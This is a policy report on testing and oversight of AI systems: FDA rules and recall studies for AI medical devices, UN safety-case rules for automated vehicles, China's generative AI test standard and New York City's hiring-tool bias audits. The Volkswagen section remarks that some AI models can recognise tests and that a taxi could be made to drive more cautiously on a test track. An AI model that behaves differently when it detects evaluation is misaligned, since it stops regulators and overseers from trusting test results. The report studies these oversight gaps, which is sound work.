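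If a version fails and the provider can't resolve the failure, the provider must record the result and not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a file transfer that corrupted the images. This exception is sensible, but it also gives a provider with a disappointing result a reason to look for a fault in the test.

Before each update, the provider runs the tests, decides whether the new version has passed, and keeps the evidence it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA. When it next applies for a change outside the plan, it should summarise the updates it has made, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. The FDA has approved the test and the pass mark in advance, which no one outside the company does for a CV sorter in the EU, but it still relies on the provider to judge the results honestly.

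### Clearance by resemblance

The tests in a plan compare later versions of a device with the original, so the plan is only as good as the original device. Critics of the 510(k) route object that the original may have had little testing on patients. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. One company shows that its program is equivalent to an earlier one, another company then compares its own program with that one, and no company in the chain has to find out whether patients do better. Lin and colleagues cite research that traces a third of the AI devices cleared this way back to devices that didn't use AI.

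Lin and colleagues also read the public summaries of the FDA's decisions on their 691 devices. The summaries gave no study design for 323 devices (46.7 per cent). Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had results on patient outcomes. Only 31 summaries described the demographics of the study participants, so a hospital usually couldn't tell whether those participants resembled its own patients. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out, but doctors and patients can't assess it.

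The FDA can reply that a provider claiming equivalence must address any technical difference that bears on safety, not just show that the devices are similar. When Congress created change control plans, it also closed one loophole by requiring that a new device be compared with the version of its predicate that the FDA reviewed, not a version since updated under a plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

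Industry's argument concerns the burden of additional requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The comments address generative AI rather than predicates, but the same point applies to both. Requiring a randomised trial for every program that measures heart volume would be wasteful, because the measurements can be checked quite well against stored scans.

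They are much less informative about a program whose value depends on what doctors do with its output. The feeding tube checker could flag every misplaced tube and help nobody if radiologists ignored the queue. The FDA acknowledges part of this problem in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring performance in use, noting that providers test many AI devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which can establish a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in a clinic change.

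### Do untested devices fail more often?

If thin evidence before clearance matters, devices without clinical validation should have more problems afterwards. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) tested this on 950 cleared devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum*. In November 2024 they checked each device against the FDA's recall database. They also used the agency's summaries to sort the devices into three groups: those with no reported validation, those validated on past data and those validated in a prospective trial. A recall doesn't always take a device off the market, since the provider may only have to correct it.

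Lee and colleagues found that 60 of the AI devices they studied, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled, 182 times in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

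Lee and colleagues found an even larger gap between publicly traded companies and others. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Another possibility is that large publicly traded companies sell more scanners and other machines, which can break in more ways than software can. The analysis didn't adjust for this.

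Hardware seems to matter a good deal. In Lin and colleagues' sample, providers had recalled 40 devices, and for 11 the only listed reason was device failure. The faults included a short battery life, a probe handle that could crack and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Testing the AI on more patients would probably not have revealed the problem with the grease. But software problems caused three-quarters of all recalls in the sample. These problems included flipped images and scans sent to the wrong patient's file.

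Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did take hardware into account. They followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024, using a statistical model that deliberately shrinks weak effects to avoid false findings. Providers had recalled 43 of the devices:

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
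| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

In the raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. Most of that gap disappeared in the full model, where devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study (95 per cent interval 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no effect. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate 4.45 times that of software alone (interval 1.92 to 10.66).

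Ren and colleagues still list missing clinical information among the factors associated with recalls, because they counted any factor with at least an 80 per cent probability of raising the risk, which is a low threshold. Together, the studies make it plausible that poorly tested devices are recalled more often, but Lee and colleagues' figure of 2.8 is probably too high an estimate of what testing alone would prevent. Neither study can show that a clinical trial would have prevented any particular recall.

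Recalls are also an incomplete measure of failure, because someone has to notice a fault first. Lin and colleagues report that AI devices have lower rates of recalls and adverse events than other 510(k) devices. The AI devices may be safer, or their mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Reports that can't capture a slow decline

US law requires providers, importers and hospitals to report certain harmful events. Providers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports go into MAUDE, an FDA database. Babic and colleagues searched it for AI devices and linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These aren't necessarily the worst devices, because their providers may report more diligently, and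 the database doesn't record how often people use each product.

None of the reports gave the location of the event, so nobody can check whether a model is failing at one particular hospital, which is a common way for AI to fail. Seventy-three per cent didn't record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for medical devices overall. The date was missing from 32 per cent, compared with 22 per cent overall.

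The labels on the reports were also unreliable. Two reports, both about the glucose monitor, recorded a death, but the caller in one later said the death was unrelated, and nothing in the other suggested that the device had contributed to the death. In another case, a patient got a negative result from a heart analysis and later needed urgent treatment. The provider reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst rather than the software.

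Better forms would fix some of this, but not a problem that Babic and colleagues identify. Suppose a program estimates that a patient has an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and she turns out to be healthy. The program may have worked perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but the reporting system collects single cases, and no single case reveals the error.

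The feeding tube checker could decline in the same way. Suppose a group of hospitals sees 50 misplaced tubes a month, and a change in how nurses position patients lowers the checker's sensitivity from 89 to 80 per cent. It would then miss about ten tubes a month instead of five or six. That difference could easily be chance in a single month, but after six months the checker would have missed about 60 tubes instead of 33, which is almost certainly not chance. A radiologist who finds a missed tube further down the queue has little reason to report it, because it looks like an ordinary miss.

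Babic and colleagues propose that providers report every three months on significant changes in their training data and in the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They also want providers to check whether similar patients get similar results. These measures would help with changes the provider knows about, but the provider of the tube checker might never hear about the nurses.

### Measuring performance in use

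The FDA began trying to fill this gap in January 2025 with draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole lifecycle, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Its topics include transparency, bias, data quality, cybersecurity and how people use the device, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025). Healthcare Purchasing News reports in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Development and Marketing of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the draft also advises providers on how and when to describe their plans for monitoring performance after release. Following this advice, the tube checker's provider could explain to the FDA before clearance how it would detect a fall in sensitivity.

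Later in 2025 the FDA asked the public how to do such monitoring. Its request for comment, open until 1 December, covered which measures and data sources people use, what should trigger a closer look, and how doctors' habits affect a device over time. The agency was especially interested in methods already widely used in clinics. It said it was not proposing a policy change.

As of late 2026, neither document imposes a duty. The lifecycle guidance still appears to be a draft, and even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

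In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that again raises the question of monitoring, along with risk assessment and testing before release. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes the proposed framework as sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber supports the idea but wants it refined. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

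Monitoring the tube checker, at least, wouldn't be technically difficult. A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, so a hospital could compare the program's flags with the radiologists' findings each month and send the totals to the provider. Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, US law puts no general duty on hospitals to do this, so the provider would have to negotiate with each hospital for the data.

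## Automated vehicles: safety cases, audits and monitoring on the road

A company that makes self-driving cars, unlike the feeding tube checker's provider, can collect performance data directly from its product, and new United Nations rules will require it to do so. The company must also explain in writing why it believes the car is safe, and in many countries an authority has to accept that explanation before the car goes on sale. For the most capable AI models, the EU requires a similar explanation but no approval. Vehicle law therefore comes closer than the AI Act or US medical device law to making a provider show that it understands its system.

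### Two votes and a waiting period

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules for automated vehicles under two treaties (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. It will bind the countries that apply it, and each will recognise the others' approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. A country that decides it can't adopt the template must tell the forum why, according to a notice from the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

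Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which seems unlikely because the countries that voted in June were unanimous. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027. The official guidance on how to interpret it may come later, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for the guidance's possible adoption. The first authorities to assess a car may therefore have to do so without it.

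China has moved faster with its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving, although driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. NHTSA is collecting comments on new guidance until July 2027, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases among the possible chapters.

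The UN rules cover systems that do all the driving under defined conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather. They include systems that may ask a person to take over, but not driver aids such as adaptive cruise control.

### A safety case for one crossing

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. A full safety case for a car would contain hundreds of claims. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

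Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a city at night, and one of its claims is that they yield to pedestrians at least as reliably as a careful driver would. The company divides this into four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The taxi detects a pedestrian from at least 40 metres away | 3,000 night-time encounters with hired pedestrians, and no late detections |
| 2. Once it has detected someone who is about to cross, it brakes in time | 200,000 simulated crossings, 500 of which the company repeated on a test track |
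| 3. If a sensor fails, the taxi slows down and stops safely | 400 track runs in which engineers switched off one sensor at a time |
| 4. The tests cover the streets and weather in which the taxi will work | A catalogue of crossings from a year of driving with a human at the wheel |

The argument connects the claims. The taxi travels at up to 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It covers 6.9 metres in the half second it takes to react, then another 13.9² / (2 × 6), or about 16.1 metres, while braking at 6 metres per second squared. It therefore needs 23 metres to stop, and detecting people at 40 metres leaves 17 metres to spare. Claim 3 deals with broken sensors, and claim 4 gives a reason to expect the same results on real streets.

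### What an assessor could attack

An assessor might first check whether the 3,000 encounters were independent. If they were, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the taxi detects fewer than 0.1 per cent of pedestrians too late. But suppose the company hired only 30 people, and each crossed the road a hundred times in the same clothes. If the taxi either always or never detects a particular person in time, the company has tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit on late detections is about 10 per cent. The 30 may not have included anyone in a black coat. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent could be too high, because a fleet that meets 20,000 pedestrians a night might detect up to 20 of them too late.

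The argument also assumes that the taxi can detect the pedestrian from 40 metres away. A child who steps out from behind a parked van may be only 10 metres away, and the taxi can stop in that distance only at about 30 km/h or less. The company therefore needs evidence for a fifth claim, that the taxi slows down beside parked vans.

In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of her, and that its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. An assessor who knew of this case would check whether a company's catalogue of test scenarios includes people with bicycles, wheelchairs and shopping trolleys, and people who cross in the middle of a block.

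The assessor could also object that nothing in the table measures a human driver. The rules don't specify how to measure one. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the human benchmark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One manufacturer might compare its system with a model of a driver who has a fixed reaction time, while another might check its system against a list of what a careful driver does. Whether a taxi passes could depend on the manufacturer's choice of method.

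The company had to write down its reasoning, and this revealed the problem with the parked van without anyone running a test. The problem could have gone unnoticed in a file of pass rates. A safety case therefore does reveal something about whether the provider understands its system. But claim 1 still depends on a behavioural evaluation of a neural network, and the company could defend that claim with a larger and more varied sample without knowing why the network detects some coats less reliably than others.

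### Auditing the company and testing the car

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it finds and controls risks throughout the vehicle's life. Someone has to audit this system, and Sandhu and colleagues note that the obligations extend to suppliers and software developers. An auditor might trace one near miss through the company to find out who heard about it first, whether the engineers responsible for claim 1 learned of it, and whether they could have stopped the next software release.

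The manufacturer then has to test the car in simulation, on a closed track and on real roads, because each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. A simulator can run 200,000 crossings in a weekend, but it may get the glare from wet asphalt wrong. A track has real asphalt, and the car can hit a dummy there without injuring anyone, but the company chooses the situations. On public roads the situations are real, but dangerous ones are rare.

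Under the rules, manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. The taxi company could do this by comparing its 500 track runs with the same crossings in the simulator. If the taxi stopped on average 2 metres closer to the dummy on the track than in the simulator, the company would have to correct the simulator or allow for the difference. An authority may also ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

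The rules contain few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). This approach makes statistical sense. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its self-driving car does no worse. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would take more than four years to drive that far, and the company would have updated the software many times by then.

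The rules also assume that a car doesn't learn while it drives. If it did, the car that the authority assessed in March might behave differently by June without an update.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

For decades, regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published schedule of speeds while the car stood on rollers. The schedule meant that every manufacturer faced the same test and any laboratory could repeat it, but it also allowed a car's software to detect the test.

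In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in two diesel Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. The BMW mostly stayed within the US limit for nitrogen oxides. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that barely helped. In September 2015, while US regulators were refusing to approve its new diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that the cars' software detected the test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software turned the emission controls fully on in the laboratory and weakened them on the road.

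About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

More laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. The researchers, who had not set out to catch Volkswagen, found the discrepancy by changing the test conditions. European officials were already developing a road test because earlier studies had found a gap between laboratory and road emissions, and member states agreed on binding limits for it a month after the scandal broke. Since September 2017, manufacturers have had to test new types of car on public roads with portable equipment. At first the cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, which was generous but far below what the researchers had measured.

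The EU also added checks on cars already in use. Since September 2020 each member state has had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year. The Commission can test vehicles too, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

The maker of a self-driving taxi could cheat in a similar way by programming it to drive more cautiously at the coordinates of the authority's test track. Some AI models can recognise tests without being programmed to. Engineers could also, more innocently, practise on the situations the authority tests most often until the taxi handles them much better than anything else. In all these cases, results would be better on the track than on the street, so an authority needs data from both.

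### What Cruise left out

Under the UN rules, vehicles must have a device that stores data about automated driving. According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit data on safety performance every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the approved conditions. But manufacturers write the reports themselves, and a case from San Francisco shows how much they can leave out.

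On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting regulators. They played or tried to play a video of the crash, which a poor internet connection interrupted in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation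 of the crash.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate didn't find that staff had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards officials, among other things. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid these penalties:

- $1.5 million to NHTSA, which also required extra reports on its cars and a plan for complying with the reporting rules
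- $500,000 as a criminal fine, under an agreement that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions
- $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission

These sums total about $2.1 million, which is trivial for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A regulator that can suspend a permit therefore has much more influence over a company's reporting than one that can only fine it. California's frontier model law allows the state only to impose fines.

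The crash would also have exposed a gap in a safety case like the taxi company's, because all of its claims concern what happens before a collision. The programmers meant pulling over as a safety measure, and it is usually the right response to a minor crash, but here it was dangerous because the software didn't know where the woman was. That November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. An authority that had been told only about the collision, and not what the car did afterward, would have had no reason to ask for this change.

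### The Nimrod and its paperwork

The strongest criticism of safety cases comes from an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

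Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the danger. He recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, that the air force had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session when forty per cent of the risks were still open or inadequately controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

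Those involved in the RAF Nimrod's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case therefore became "a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", according to the inquiry report quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. A robotaxi company with ten million uneventful miles could easily make the same assumption. Its engineers would then look for evidence that the taxi is safe rather than for ways it could kill someone.

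Haddon-Cave found that other military safety cases had faults similar to those in the Nimrod's. They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and went unused once the consultants had been paid. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was sound. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard much the same about the railways.

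He still wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable" when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. He also agreed with safety researchers at the University of York that a case should argue that the risks are under control, and point out where they aren't, rather than argue that the system is safe. One of those researchers, Tim Kelly, stresses that a safety case needs a skilled critic as well as a skilled author.

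Defenders also reply that the Nimrod's safety case came decades too late. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, say that the researchers who developed the method wanted engineers to build the case alongside the system and keep it up to date throughout its life. They reject the charge that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. They also concede that the evidence for the method is poor. Much of it consists of interviews with practitioners and accounts of successful projects, and no one has shown that safety cases are at least as good a use of money as alternatives such as following detailed technical standards. The Nimrod disaster can't settle that question either, since a single accident doesn't show how many others safety cases have prevented.

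The UN rules adopt some of these remedies. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, the tests provide fresh evidence, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the car. But the manufacturer, which wants to sell the car, still writes the safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator and the armed services to write the cases because manufacturers and consultants had done it badly. It is hard to see who else could write them for automated cars, since a transport ministry could hardly explain the manufacturer's neural network. This makes it more important for the authority to employ people who would notice the parked van.

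Monitoring doesn't guarantee that anyone will reopen a safety case. Nimrods had been leaking fuel since the 1970s, and people came to treat the leaks as normal. If the taxi company logs twelve late detections of people in dark coats in its first month, it could file them as minor events in which nobody was hurt. It should instead go back to claim 1, whose evidence included nobody in a dark coat, and keep the taxis off the streets at night until it has tested how well they detect people in dark coats.

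## Laws that prescribe the test: China's generative AI standard and New York City's bias audit

Under the UN rules for automated vehicles and the EU's AI Act, the company largely decides which tests to run and what counts as passing. China and New York City have written part of the test themselves. A Chinese standard for generative AI specifies how many questions a provider must ask its chatbot and what share of the answers must be acceptable. New York City gives auditors of hiring software a formula but sets no passing score.

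### Filing a chatbot in China

Since August 2023 China has required a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most public chatbots. A company that wants to launch a homework chatbot, for example, has to assess it, or pay a third party to do so, and submit the report when it files with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator.

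TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set the first detailed test for these reports in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment, and the manager responsible for the assessment's legal side must all sign it. A chatbot that meets some requirements and fails others gets the overall result "partially met", and the company must explain each failure and how it plans to fix it. TC260-003 doesn't specify whether officials may accept a filing with that result.

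In November 2025 the test became part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Companies whose services have to pass the test, including Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped to draft the standard, according to the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, and most of the numbers are in an appendix "for reference", although the main pass mark of 90 per cent is in the body. But companies need officials to accept their filings, so they have a good reason to use the method officials expect.

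### Thirty-one risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and the company needs a minimum number of test questions for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health | 50 |
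| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical answers | 20 |

The first group mixes political censorship with matters most governments would regard as safety. An answer that promotes terrorism and an answer that harms the national image each count as one failure, so a reader can't tell from the final score which kind the chatbot tends to give.

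The list has no separate category for help with biological weapons or for models that escape human control, two of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice prioritises. TC260-003 told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help somebody build a weapon, but it set no test questions on these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

### Three question banks

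The company needs three banks of questions, and has to update them at least once a month:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the chatbot must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot must answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

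The third bank prevents the company from passing by making the chatbot refuse anything that sounds political. It must include at least 20 questions on each of its subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. For example, refusing to tell a pupil how the National People's Congress works would probably count as a failure.

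The Chinese standard also sets pass marks for training data. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content, so a sample of 4,000 may contain up to 160 bad items. If more than 5 per cent of a source's content is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not use that source.

The company has to carry out a new safety assessment after an important update to the model. The standard doesn't define "important", so the company would have to decide whether retraining on this year's textbooks counts.

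### What a passing chatbot may still get wrong

A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, answer 15 of 300 questions that it should have refused, and still pass. The questions concentrate on risky subjects, so this doesn't mean that a tenth of its everyday answers would be harmful. The standard also defines the model's output as the text before any further processing, so users may see fewer bad answers if the company filters them.

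But the failures can all be on the same few subjects. Suppose the company's bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 each on gender, age and health discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 75 of these. If the chatbot gave discriminatory answers to all of them and made no other mistakes, it would score about 92.5 per cent and pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this, as with the feeding tube checker's X-ray machines, but the company would need more questions on each risk.

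The company also writes its own questions. If it scores 97 per cent and a competitor scores 92 per cent, the competitor may have written harder ones. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but doesn't require the company to keep those questions separate from the ones in its assessment. The monthly updates reduce this problem, but the standard sets no minimum share of questions to replace.

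Officials therefore test the models themselves as well as reading the company's report. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that local offices of the Cyberspace Administration were putting large batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping. The officials also reviewed training data. An employee of one company said its model had failed at first, for reasons that weren't clear, and that the process took months.

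These official tests are harder to prepare for because the company hasn't seen the questions, and a company that meets every published pass mark still can't know whether its chatbot will be approved. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

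### The impact ratio

New York City regulates the employer rather than the company that makes the software. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers may use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose employees for promotion only after an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias. They must also give job applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using such a tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

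The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-300 Definitions* define as follows:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of applicants in a group whom the tool moves forward. In an official example from the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 per cent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 per cent. No group has a higher rate than white applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or about 0.84. A ratio of 1 means the tool selects both groups at the same rate.

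If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure works badly when an employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the supermarket, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 1.00, but if the supermarket interviews only the top twenty applicants, all of them could be men.

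The auditor must calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Another official example shows why the combinations matter. A tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men. But only 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 per cent of people in the highest-scoring groups, so their ratio is 0.33. Twelve people are too few to prove much, but a gap that large would justify further investigation.

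The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate. In the first example, the lowest ratio in any table is 0.789, for Native American women. Only 17 of the more than 2,500 applicants are in this group, so the auditor could lawfully omit their ratio. The law doesn't require any calculation for age or disability.

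### A yearly audit with no pass mark

An employer may not keep using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

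The employer must publish a summary on its website, or link to one. The summary has to include the date of the audit, where the data came from, the number of applicants, how many people the auditor left out because their sex or ethnicity was unknown, and both the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios calculated from them, which lets readers check the arithmetic.

But Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this or any other threshold. The enforcing agency only reminds employers that other laws prohibit discrimination.

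The auditor should normally use data from real applicants. Several employers may pool their data, even if they are hiring for different types of job, but each employer relying on the audit must have contributed data or be using the tool for the first time. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide a problem at one company. Suppose the sorter selects 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women at the supermarket, a ratio of 0.60. At the other employers, it selects 2,250 of 4,500 men and 2,250 of 4,500 women. In the pooled data, it selects 50 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women, so the supermarket can publish a ratio of 0.96.

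### 391 employers, 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to search for the audits as a job applicant would. A few months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the findings and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

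The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Even so, 18 is a small number, given that surveys suggest hiring software is widespread.

Nobody outside these companies can know whether about 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and needn't explain its answer. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which the city defines as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Suppose two supermarket chains use the same CV sorter. One gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, and experience and availability 30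 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally and doesn't need one.

If neither chain publishes an audit, an outsider can't tell whether either has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, might never have heard of the law, or might have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

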